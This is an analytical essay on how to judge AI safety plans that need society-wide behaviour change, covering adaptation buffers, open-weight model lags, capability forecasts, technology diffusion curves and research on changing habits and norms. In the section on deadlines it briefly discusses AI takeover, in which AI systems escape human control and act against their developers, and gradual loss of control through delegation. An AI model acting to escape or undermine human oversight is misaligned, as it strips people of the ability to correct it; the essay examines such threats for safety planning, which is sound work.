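# Judging AI safety plans that depend on society-wide behaviour change

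## Which safety plans need society-wide change, and how long do they have?

AI safety plans are proposals for preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through human misuse or by acting against human interests. Each plan has a theory of change, which is the chain of steps its backers expect to lead from a first action to the final result. In a plan to protect hospitals from AI-assisted hacking, for example, an agency publishes guidance on securing hospital computers, managers read it and find the money, technicians install the tools, attackers fail to get in, and patients continue to receive care. The whole chain is at most as likely to hold as its least likely step.

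Many plans include a step in which very large numbers of people or organisations must do something new. Adoption is the decision of one person or organisation to use a technology or follow a practice, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. A hospital adopts a tool when it installs it, but the safety of a country's patients depends on diffusion, which could mean several thousand hospitals installing the tool over a decade. Ordinary public policy can often wait for diffusion, but some plans have to be in place before AI reaches a certain level of ability. Anyone judging such a plan needs to know how many people must act and how much time they have.

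### Who has to act

Some AI safety plans are society-wide, meaning they work only if a large share of people or organisations change their behaviour. Programmers can harden software by removing the flaws that AI-equipped attackers would exploit, but this protects only the organisations that install the corrected versions. Public vigilance requires ordinary people to make a habit of doubting unexpected voice messages and too-convenient videos. Proposals for better collective reasoning rely on improved tools for forecasting, fact-checking and debate to lead whole societies to wiser decisions about AI, but these tools do little if only enthusiasts use them.

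These plans differ in how much benefit they deliver before adoption is widespread. A hospital that patches its servers is safer right away, whatever other hospitals do, but a tool for public reasoning may not change any national decision until a substantial part of the electorate or the civil service relies on it. A plan's adoption threshold is the share of adopters below which it yields little or no benefit. A plan with a high threshold can make years of progress toward it and still have delivered no benefit by its deadline.

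Plans that work through voters require less of each person. A campaign to make AI an election issue needs many people to vote or protest differently, but nobody has to learn a new routine at work, and a legislature later imposes the actual restriction on AI. Other plans depend directly on governments, for example to buy vaccines or criminalise a harmful use. Few-developer plans involve the fewest actors, because only a handful of AI companies, or governments acting on them, need to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or guard it against theft.

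Only some government plans need society-wide change. A law that binds five AI companies belongs with the few-developer plans. But if a law requires every clinic and waterworks to replace its software, the legal duty changes only how hard they try, and the plan still isn't complete until all of them have done it.

### Where a plan interrupts the path to harm

Knowing who acts does not tell us what the action is meant to stop. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain with five steps: development, in which someone builds an AI capability; diffusion, in which the capability becomes available to various users; use, in which someone employs the system in a way that could cause harm; initial harm; and wider impact. The paper uses "diffusion" to mean access, but diffusion as defined above means adoption, so "availability" is a safer name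 for the second step.

The paper's running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. The use occurs when a criminal has a new general-purpose model write such messages automatically and sends them to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs if an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's confidential files. The impact may include lost lives if the company makes weapons and the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it.

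Bernardi and colleagues use the term "capability-modifying" for interventions on a system's development and availability. A developer can decline to build a system with a certain ability, or train a system to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also release a system in stages, or keep it on its own computers and let customers use it only over the internet, so that those who break the rules can be cut off.

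Adaptive interventions take the existing capabilities, and the list of people who have them, as given. They come in later, and Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three kinds by the step each one precedes:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or costlier to attempt. The company in the example could stop exposing the names and contact details of its staff, and the state could make punishment likely enough to deter.
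- **Defence** accepts that the messages arrive and tries to make them fail. The company trains employees to recognise phishing, installs software that flags suspicious mail, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy** accepts that the break-in has succeeded and limits the damage that follows. The company can have planted false documents among the real ones. Governments can make it less attractive for staff with relevant know-how to go and work for the foreign buyer, since stolen papers are often hard to use without people who understand them.

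Whether a plan is capability-modifying or adaptive is only loosely related to whether it needs few actors or many. One company can plant false documents. One authority can rerun a manipulated election, a remedy Bernardi and colleagues list, citing precedents in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia. Anti-phishing training, however, protects an economy only once most of the firms worth attacking provide it.

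Capability-modifying plans also have to cover more people over time. Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule for everyone able to build a model of that strength would have covered one or two companies at first and dozens soon after. Bernardi and colleagues expect such rules eventually to cover individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

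Adaptation takes time because a society must identify and assess a risk, find and compare responses, put the chosen ones in place, measure whether they work, and then start again. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep this cycle going "resilience". They expect the cycle to stall where government, business and the public do not share an understanding of the danger, where institutions lack money or technical skill, or where countries fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, even though cigarettes changed more slowly than AI does.

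### Two kinds of deadline

The deadline for a safety plan is the arrival of some AI capability, but the date depends on who must have that capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target, which produce quite different deadlines.

A frontier target concerns the most advanced AI systems at any given time, whatever they can do. For example, someone who wants to know how close the leading companies are to human-level AI has a frontier target. These systems are the largest and most expensive, so the number of places to watch stays small even as the technology advances.

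A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Monitoring gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin with the large enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but AI does. By Toner's account, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

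The same fall in cost also gives defenders an opening. A dangerous ability appears first in a few costly models and only later in cheap ones, so for a while society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and they cannot yet do it. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer. It runs from the date on which people can clearly foresee the capability (F) to the date on which it is widely available (W). If R is the date on which the best models first have it, the buffer has two parts:

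B = W − F = (R − F) + (W − R)

The term R − F is advance warning, and W − R is the lag between the best models and the models anyone can get.

Toner proposes lengthening the buffer at both ends. Limited restrictions can delay W, and she counts the existing practice of keeping frontier models private, with openly available equivalents following later, as one of them. Better forecasting can bring F forward. Her example is uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. She judged that the buffer had already begun for the ability to help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported evaluations suggesting that its models were "on the cusp" of that ability.

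Toner lists many things to do during the buffer, offered as a sketch and not as expert advice. They include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about coming attacks and helping them rework their security, getting the newest AI abilities into widely used defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. A government can buy a stockpile by itself, but the infrastructure plan is fully society-wide because thousands of operators must each change how they work. People who favour indefinite restriction doubt that such efforts can succeed in time, and Toner acknowledges that they might not, since several new threats could arrive within a few years or the overhaul of infrastructure could prove too difficult. She also worries that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the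 formula, F would then fall on or after W, leaving no buffer.

She does not extend the argument to AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves escape human control, because humanity has no experience of machines that are smarter and more capable than people. It does have long experience of new technologies giving bad actors stronger tools, and it has usually adapted. The buffer also helps less against takeover. It protects against misuse because, for a time, only a few developers have the dangerous ability, and they have no wish to attack anyone. A system that might act against its own developers is dangerous from date R, inside the company that built it, so the lag before outsiders get a copy doesn't help, which leaves only the advance warning.

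Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to a loss of control, but a gradual one, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions because AI makes them faster or seems to make them better. Their measures, such as human approval for high-stakes decisions and agencies that can remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role, depend on people still being able to overrule the system. The two positions are compatible, and together they give a rough rule that plans against misuse or slow dependence can use time after a capability first appears, while a plan against takeover has to finish earlier.

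### How much time follows the first appearance

Recent measurements allow an estimate of W − R, the part of the buffer after the best models acquire an ability.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for the research group Epoch AI that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 model. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Prices drop by 66% a quarter when a performance level is new and by 32% a quarter two years later, so most of the fall happens just as defenders are beginning to understand what the new ability means.

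For a safety plan, though, price is an imperfect guide. The cheapest model at a given score may run on its developer's own computers, where the developer can still refuse requests and close accounts. The five benchmarks in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full version of the analysis, also cover mathematics, science and games of skill, but not hacking or laboratory work with viruses.

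Open-weight models give a better indication of the date W. Anyone can download and run these models' trained parameters, or weights, and after publication the developer can no longer withdraw them or enforce conditions on their use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. At launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon Ergo was 175.

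Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the intervening 29 days. The lag grows by one day each day and drops when a new open model appears, so a single reading can mislead by a month or more in either direction. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

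Other measures give longer lags than Raschka's 93 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate. The leading open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April, and no open-weight model had matched it half a year later. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, but they suggest that the lag differs between abilities and that a plan to harden software should use the cybersecurity figure, which allows more time.

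Toner wrote of a lag of "months or years". On current figures, it is between two and seven months. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The true lag would then be longer, but defenders outside the laboratory cannot use time they do not know they have. A single company can train its staff in half a year. A plan that needs thousands of organisations to act, and that starts only once the dangerous ability has appeared, needs evidence that they can act quickly enough. Most of the time for such a plan has to come from advance warning, which depends on forecasts.

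### What forecasters expect

Forecasters argue most over a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the horizon on METR's tasks, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by about ten in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

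The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so such an error would move a deadline by only a little over four months.

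A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are too unlike real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If task lengths in real work were growing as fast as on METR's tests, a gap of that size would amount to a delay of about a year and a half, which would help but would not be enough for a plan that needs ten years. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the delay will get longer every month.

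On the other side, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The evaluators, who had extensive access to the company, would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can do little to check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

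The assessment nevertheless moved forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. All of them now think it likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more confident that this would set off a runaway acceleration, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

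Other forecasters give quite different dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate that Patel published that November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts are of different events, so averaging their dates would be meaningless. Even so, serious and well-informed forecasters differ by more than a decade.

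Past forecasting errors give some reason to expect faster AI progress than most people predict. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Practised generalist forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd himself, more bullish than most, had forecast that models would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

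In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a similar surprise. In January, her median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March a model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five hours for the leading model when she made the forecast, and she already considered her numbers much too conservative. METR's later figure of 27 hours looks close to her original median, but it comes from the harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether her forecast was right. Underestimates like this also reduce the adaptation buffer, however long the open-weight lag turns out to be, because people have less warning when they see a capability coming late.

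### From a date to a probability

None of this evidence supports naming a year. It supports a capability timeline, a forecast in the form of probabilities spread over many possible dates, and a plan has some chance of finishing before each of them. If a plan starts at time S, needs a period T to reach the adoption it depends on, and faces a deadline D, then the probability that it finishes in time is

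P(in time) = P(S + T < D)

where T is uncertain as well as D. The event behind D depends on the plan. For hardened software it is the wide availability of a certain hacking ability, which trails the frontier by some months. For a plan that hopes to prevent a takeover through wiser collective decisions, it is the arrival of the dangerous system itself.

Whether a plan is likely to finish in time depends on the whole distribution of forecasts, not just the medians. Suppose a plan begins in January 2027 and needs five years, and someone deciding whether to fund it finds two schools of forecasters equally credible. One school has a median of 2027 for the relevant capability and gives the plan a 10% chance of finishing before it arrives. The other has a median of 2040 and gives the plan a 70% chance. Averaging these probabilities gives 40%, so the plan is more likely than not to be late. Averaging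 the medians instead gives a date in 2033 or 2034, which makes a plan that finishes at the end of 2031 seem to have a comfortable margin.

That 40% may still justify the plan, particularly if it needs few resources or protects each adopter from the first day. Under the same forecast, a plan with a high adoption threshold loses nearly all its value if AI arrives early. Anyone proposing such a plan therefore needs good evidence about T, the time mass adoption takes.

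## How quickly have technologies spread?

Most of the good evidence about how long adoption takes comes from economists who study technologies. They have counted acres of corn, telephone lines and computers, and for some countries their data cover two centuries. They usually find that adoption rises slowly for years, then steeply, and then levels off.

### The logistic curve

The standard description of that shape is the logistic curve:

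A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of potential adopters who have adopted by time t, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The ceiling K is the share at which adoption levels off, which may be well below 100%. The date t0 is when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. The speed r is roughly the yearly growth rate of adoption while adopters are still rare.

The classic first use of the curve is the economist Zvi Griliches's 1957 paper on hybrid corn, a high-yielding crop for which farmers had to buy new seed each year. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) treats that paper as the starting point of the theory of technological diffusion. Griliches fitted a separate curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in each state. Iowa's farmers went from 10% to 90% in about four years, while farmers in the South started later,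 moved more slowly and levelled off at a lower share. Griliches attributed most of the difference to profit. Seed companies entered the richest markets first, and farmers switched faster where hybrid corn earned them more per acre.

The time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling depends only on r. At 10%, the term e^(−r(t − t0)) equals 9, which happens ln(9)/r before t0. At 90%, it equals 1/9, which happens ln(9)/r after t0. The rise therefore takes 2 ln(9)/r, or about 4.4/r.

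Suppose a security practice takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, so that r is about 0.44. If 1% of people have already adopted it and everyone eventually will, adoption is about 4% after three years, 8% after five, 45% after ten and 88% after fifteen. A practice that spreads "in ten years" by the usual measure therefore needs more than fifteen to go from 1% to 90%, because it takes five and a half years to reach 10%. If a plan that relies on this practice began in January 2027, 92% of the population would still not have adopted it at the start of 2032.

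The same curve gives the time a plan needs to get from a starting share a to its adoption threshold h:

T = [ln(h/(K − h)) − ln(a/(K − a))] / r

In the example, adoption takes 10.5 years to reach the 50% threshold. Recruiting twice as many adopters before the start shortens this by only 1.6 years, whereas doubling r halves it. If only 60% of people will ever adopt, T rises to almost 13 years, and if the ceiling is below 50%, the plan never reaches its threshold. Early figures do little to distinguish these cases, because a practice that will reach 95% and one that will stall at 40% look much the same in their third year.

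Economists explain the S shape in two main ways, which Fink and colleagues review. In the first, potential adopters differ in size, skills or money, and each adopts once the technology becomes worthwhile for it. In the second, adopters affect each other. For example, people learn from earlier adopters, or gain less from the technology once their competitors have it. Someone trying to raise r would want to know which explanation applies, because lower prices matter most in the first and demonstrations in the second.

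Many safety plans depend on firms, which often adopt new technologies more slowly than Iowa's farmers did. In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads, most of which required expensive new equipment. It took between about one and fifteen years for half of the major firms to adopt each innovation, and about eight years on average.

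### First arrival is not widespread use

The largest datasets compare whole countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimated an average lag of 42 years from 25 technologies. Fink and colleagues, working for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, added mobile networks and clean energy and found an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies in 139 countries.

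Newer technologies arrive sooner. Fink and colleagues say the lag before a technology arrives fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match their detailed estimates, which include only two inventions from after 2000, the mobile network standards 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. The average for everything invented since 1950 is about 17 years, so the 15-year figure probably covers that longer period. Lags fell under either interpretation, but the evidence for the steepest part of the decline comes from three generations of mobile network.

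It would be a mistake to use any of these lags as T. An adoption lag runs from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country, and a country has "adopted" the computer in this sense once its first few machines are running. The lag leaves out the whole climb that the logistic curve describes, so it tells us nothing about saturation, the point at which adoption nears its ceiling. It also leaves out intensity of use, meaning how much adopters use the technology once they have it. Fink and colleagues estimate lag and intensity separately, and the two often diverge:

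| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use in developing economies, as a share of that in advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The internet reached the average country within six years, but developing economies use it less than half as intensively as advanced ones. Across all 31 technologies, intensity of use in developing economies is about 53% of that in advanced economies. Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries poor countries had closed much of the gap in when technologies arrived, but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used them. The figures for mobile networks include everyone living within range of a signal,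 whether or not they own a phone that can use it, so they don't establish that 4G is an exception.

The logistic curve works for counting adopters. But in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies and found that the curve no longer described their spread once the measure included how heavily people used them. If a plan needs hospitals to run a security tool properly every day, not merely own a licence for it, the date estimated from the curve is probably too early.

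Adoption lags also depend on the start date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a 1973 General Motors prototype and calculate a lag of 37 years, most of which passed before anyone could buy a good electric car. By contrast, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), so its adoption lag is close to zero by the usual definition.

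### Generative AI: any use and daily use

The best record of generative AI's recent spread covers the United States. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, Bick, Blandin and Deming count as a user anyone aged 18 to 64 who reports using generative AI, at work or outside it. The share rose every quarter, from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports 60.8% for the newest wave of their survey, from August 2026. That one-point dip may be noise, but it is harder to dismiss the drop in use at work, from 45% of workers in May to 40.5% in August.

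*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) finds that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer and the internet did. It measures each technology's adoption from the release of its first mass-market product.

But adoption has not kept up that pace. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of users grew along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and an r of about 0.4, which takes eleven years to climb from 10% to 90%. Extended backwards, that curve would put the United States at 10% in 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed. The first 45% of adults evidently became users much faster than the next 17%, so either growth has slowed or the ceiling is well below 100%. A forecast extrapolated from the first two years would have had nearly everyone as a user by now.

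Far fewer people use AI daily than use it at all. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of people who use AI do so every week, but only a quarter do so every day. If 62% of adults are users, about 15% of adults use it daily. A Gallup poll covered in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) found a similar gap among workers in the second quarter of 2026, when 52% used AI in their jobs and 15% used it daily.

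Other polls give different figures for daily use. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts it at 24% of all American adults in February 2026. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos in which the share using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% by August. Polls a month apart should not differ by a factor of three, so the wording of the question or the choice of respondents must matter a great deal. Still, all the polls put daily use far below the 61% who use generative AI at all. The Epoch figures also suggest that existing users are using AI more often while the number of new users levels off.

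Use at work is limited in other ways too. According to the Harvard tracker, workers spend 5.3% of their hours using generative AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms actively use AI, but the executives themselves use it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten report no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the team behind the American survey, reports use by task. For more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who perform them use AI, but for fewer than 3% of tasks, at least half do.

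The relevant figure depends on the plan. If a plan requires people to have heard of AI tools and tried one, the United States has mostly met that condition. Daily use is a better guide for a plan that requires people to check every claim with an AI tool before sharing it, and it is still between an eighth and a quarter of adults.

### What makes an innovation spread fast or slowly

How long a technology takes to be adopted depends more on the technology than on the country. Fink and colleagues find that differences between technologies, taken alone, account for about 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries for about 28%.

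The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the best-known account of which differences between innovations affect how quickly they spread. His book *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962 and revised over four decades, lists five attributes. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits the adopter's values, habits and equipment. Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use, and is the only one of the five that slows adoption. Trialability is how easily someone can try it on a small scale, and observability is how easily others can see the results.

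Hybrid corn did well on most of these. A cautious farmer could plant one field with it, and the neighbours could see the harvest from the road. ChatGPT did even better, since anyone with a web browser could type a question in plain language for free and judge the answer seconds later. WIPO explains ChatGPT's speed in much the same way, saying that technologies spread faster if they have immediate benefits or run on infrastructure people already have. Electric cars, for example, had to wait for charging stations to be built.

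Rogers estimated that the five attributes explain between 49% and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. That probably overstates their value for planning. Researchers have mostly asked about the attributes after an innovation had spread or failed, when people who had adopted it were likely to remember it as simple and obviously better. The list is more useful for finding a plan's weak points than for predicting when people will adopt it.

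Rogers also singled out preventive innovations, which people adopt now to make an unwanted event less likely later. They spread slowly because their relative advantage is delayed and uncertain, and because people can't see when they have worked. A hospital that installs a new security tool pays for it immediately, and its staff may take longer to log in. If the tool works, nothing happens, and nobody can tell whether an attack would have come without it.

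Ether anaesthesia spread quickly. On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and a surgeon removed a tumour from the man's neck without the usual agony. A medical journal reported the operation in November. Surgeons in London and Paris were using ether before the end of December, and by the following summer it had reached most parts of the world.

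Antisepsis took about a generation to spread. Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, began treating wounds with carbolic acid in 1865 to kill the germs that cause infection, and published the method in 1867. He reported that deaths after amputation fell from 16 in 35 cases to 6 in 40. German surgeons took up the method in the 1870s, but many in Britain and America resisted it for much longer. In 1881, President Garfield's doctors probed his gunshot wound with unwashed fingers.

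In *Slow Ideas*, a 2013 essay in *The New Yorker*, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande compared ether, an anaesthetic, with carbolic acid, an antiseptic. Ether immediately relieved pain that surgeons could see, whereas carbolic acid killed invisible germs that caused infections days after the operation. Ether also meant that surgeons no longer had to cut into screaming patients held down by assistants. Carbolic acid gave surgeons extra work and burned their hands.

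Antisepsis may have spread more slowly than anaesthesia for reasons other than being preventive. It was more complex, Lister kept changing the procedure, and it rested on a theory of disease that many doctors rejected. Anaesthesia also took almost half a century to get started, though it then spread within a few months. The chemist Humphry Davy had suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, and Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, operated with ether in 1842 but did not publish the result until years later. Still, both innovations had the same potential adopters, and antisepsis, which saved lives later, spread far more slowly than anaesthesia, which stopped pain at once.

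### How well the comparison fits safety plans

The analysis so far uses past technologies as a reference class, a set of similar cases from which to estimate how a new case will go. This reference class has two faults that both make society-wide safety plans look faster than they are likely to be.

One limitation of this evidence is that it contains only successes. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri before them, deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. This leaves out inventions that reached a tenth of their market and then died out, as well as practices that experts recommended for decades but few people took up. Suppose only four in ten innovations of the kind a plan needs ever spread widely, and half of those do so within ten years. Someone who studies only the successes will give the plan a 50% chance of reaching mass adoption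 in a decade, when the true figure is 20%.

The other fault is that most of these technologies directly benefited the people who adopted them. A farmer with hybrid seed sold more corn, and a merchant with a telegraph learned prices sooner. Many safety measures mostly benefit other people. A company that secures its servers protects itself and the customers and suppliers whom an attacker would have reached through it, but it has no financial reason to consider the benefit to them.

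Clean energy is the closest example in the data of an innovation that benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, because it brings cleaner air and a more stable climate. Solar power, electric cars and wind power have average lags of 56, 37 and 23 years, the three longest among technologies in the study invented since 1950. According to WIPO, clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to reach even 1% of their market. High costs explain much of this, as early solar panels were too expensive for almost any use on the ground. Governments that valued the public benefit could have paid those costs sooner, but they mostly did not.

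Some safety measures may spread faster than the reference class. When a supplier updates millions of computers overnight, one decision takes the place of millions of separate decisions to adopt. Rules can also speed up or slow down adoption. WIPO reports that genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process. Software protections don't need new power lines or charging stations, but organisations' budgets, old systems and approval procedures slow their installation.

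Ten years for adoption to rise from 10% to 90%, as in the worked example, is therefore a reasonable first guess for a product that benefits its adopters. Iowa's farmers did it in four years, but many of Mansfield's firms took longer. For a preventive measure that mostly benefits others, ten years is optimistic unless something besides self-interest drives adoption, such as a legal duty, a supplier's automatic update or a fixed deadline like those that have driven some security upgrades.

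## How quickly do habits and social norms change?

Many society-wide plans depend on habits more than on products. Anyone can learn in a minute that a familiar voice on the phone may be fake, but this protects people only if they hang up and call back every time, for years. Social norms, the shared expectations about how people should behave, can make such a habit easier or harder. For example, an employee can more easily hang up on a caller who sounds like the boss if the office considers this careful rather than rude.

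### Do adults change their minds?

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, dropped the question. Sociologists explain such changes with two models. In the active updating model, adults make lasting changes to their views as they meet new people and arguments. In the settled dispositions model, people form their views by early adulthood and keep them, so a population's views change mainly as older people die and younger people with different views replace them.

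Generational replacement changes norms slowly. Roughly four million Americans turn 18 each year, so after a decade about 15% of adults are new. If 80% of these new adults hold a view that only 40% of the people they replace held, support rises by about six points in ten years. Generational replacement would therefore contribute very little to a plan with a five-year deadline.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to tell the models apart. They used panels, in which the General Social Survey put the same questions to the same people three times over four years, and wrote the models as

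Active updating: y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

Here y(t) is a person's answer in interview t, v(t) is whatever influences that person at the time, and U is a fixed personal baseline. Under active updating, the influence at one interview carries over into the next answer, so the second interview should predict the third better than the first does. Under settled dispositions, the influence fades, so the first two interviews should predict the third equally well.

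Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items from panels that ran between 2006 and 2014, and for 75 of them they found no evidence of lasting change in people's answers. One item that did show such evidence asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have repeated the new answer in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, about 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey count those 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. Most of the 183 items were also under 1% by this measure.

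That measure probably undercounts by half. People who have permanently changed always repeat the new answer, and half of the others repeat it by chance, so 147 repeats imply about 37 lasting changes. That is still less than 2% of the sample in two years.

The follow-up study, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), applies a different statistical method to the same 183 items. Its "more than 500 questions" are these items analysed separately in each of three panels, which gives 536 datasets. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the datasets and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one technique, though the study adds no new questions or respondents.

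Four years may be too short to see people change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six longer-running panels from five countries and 428 measures, and concluded that people do change persistently over their lives. A model in which each person changes at their own constant rate fit best for 297 of the measures, while a model of settled dispositions fit best for only 112. But the changes were small. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put Lersch's average at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, enough to move someone from the exact middle of the population to roughly the 53rd percentile.

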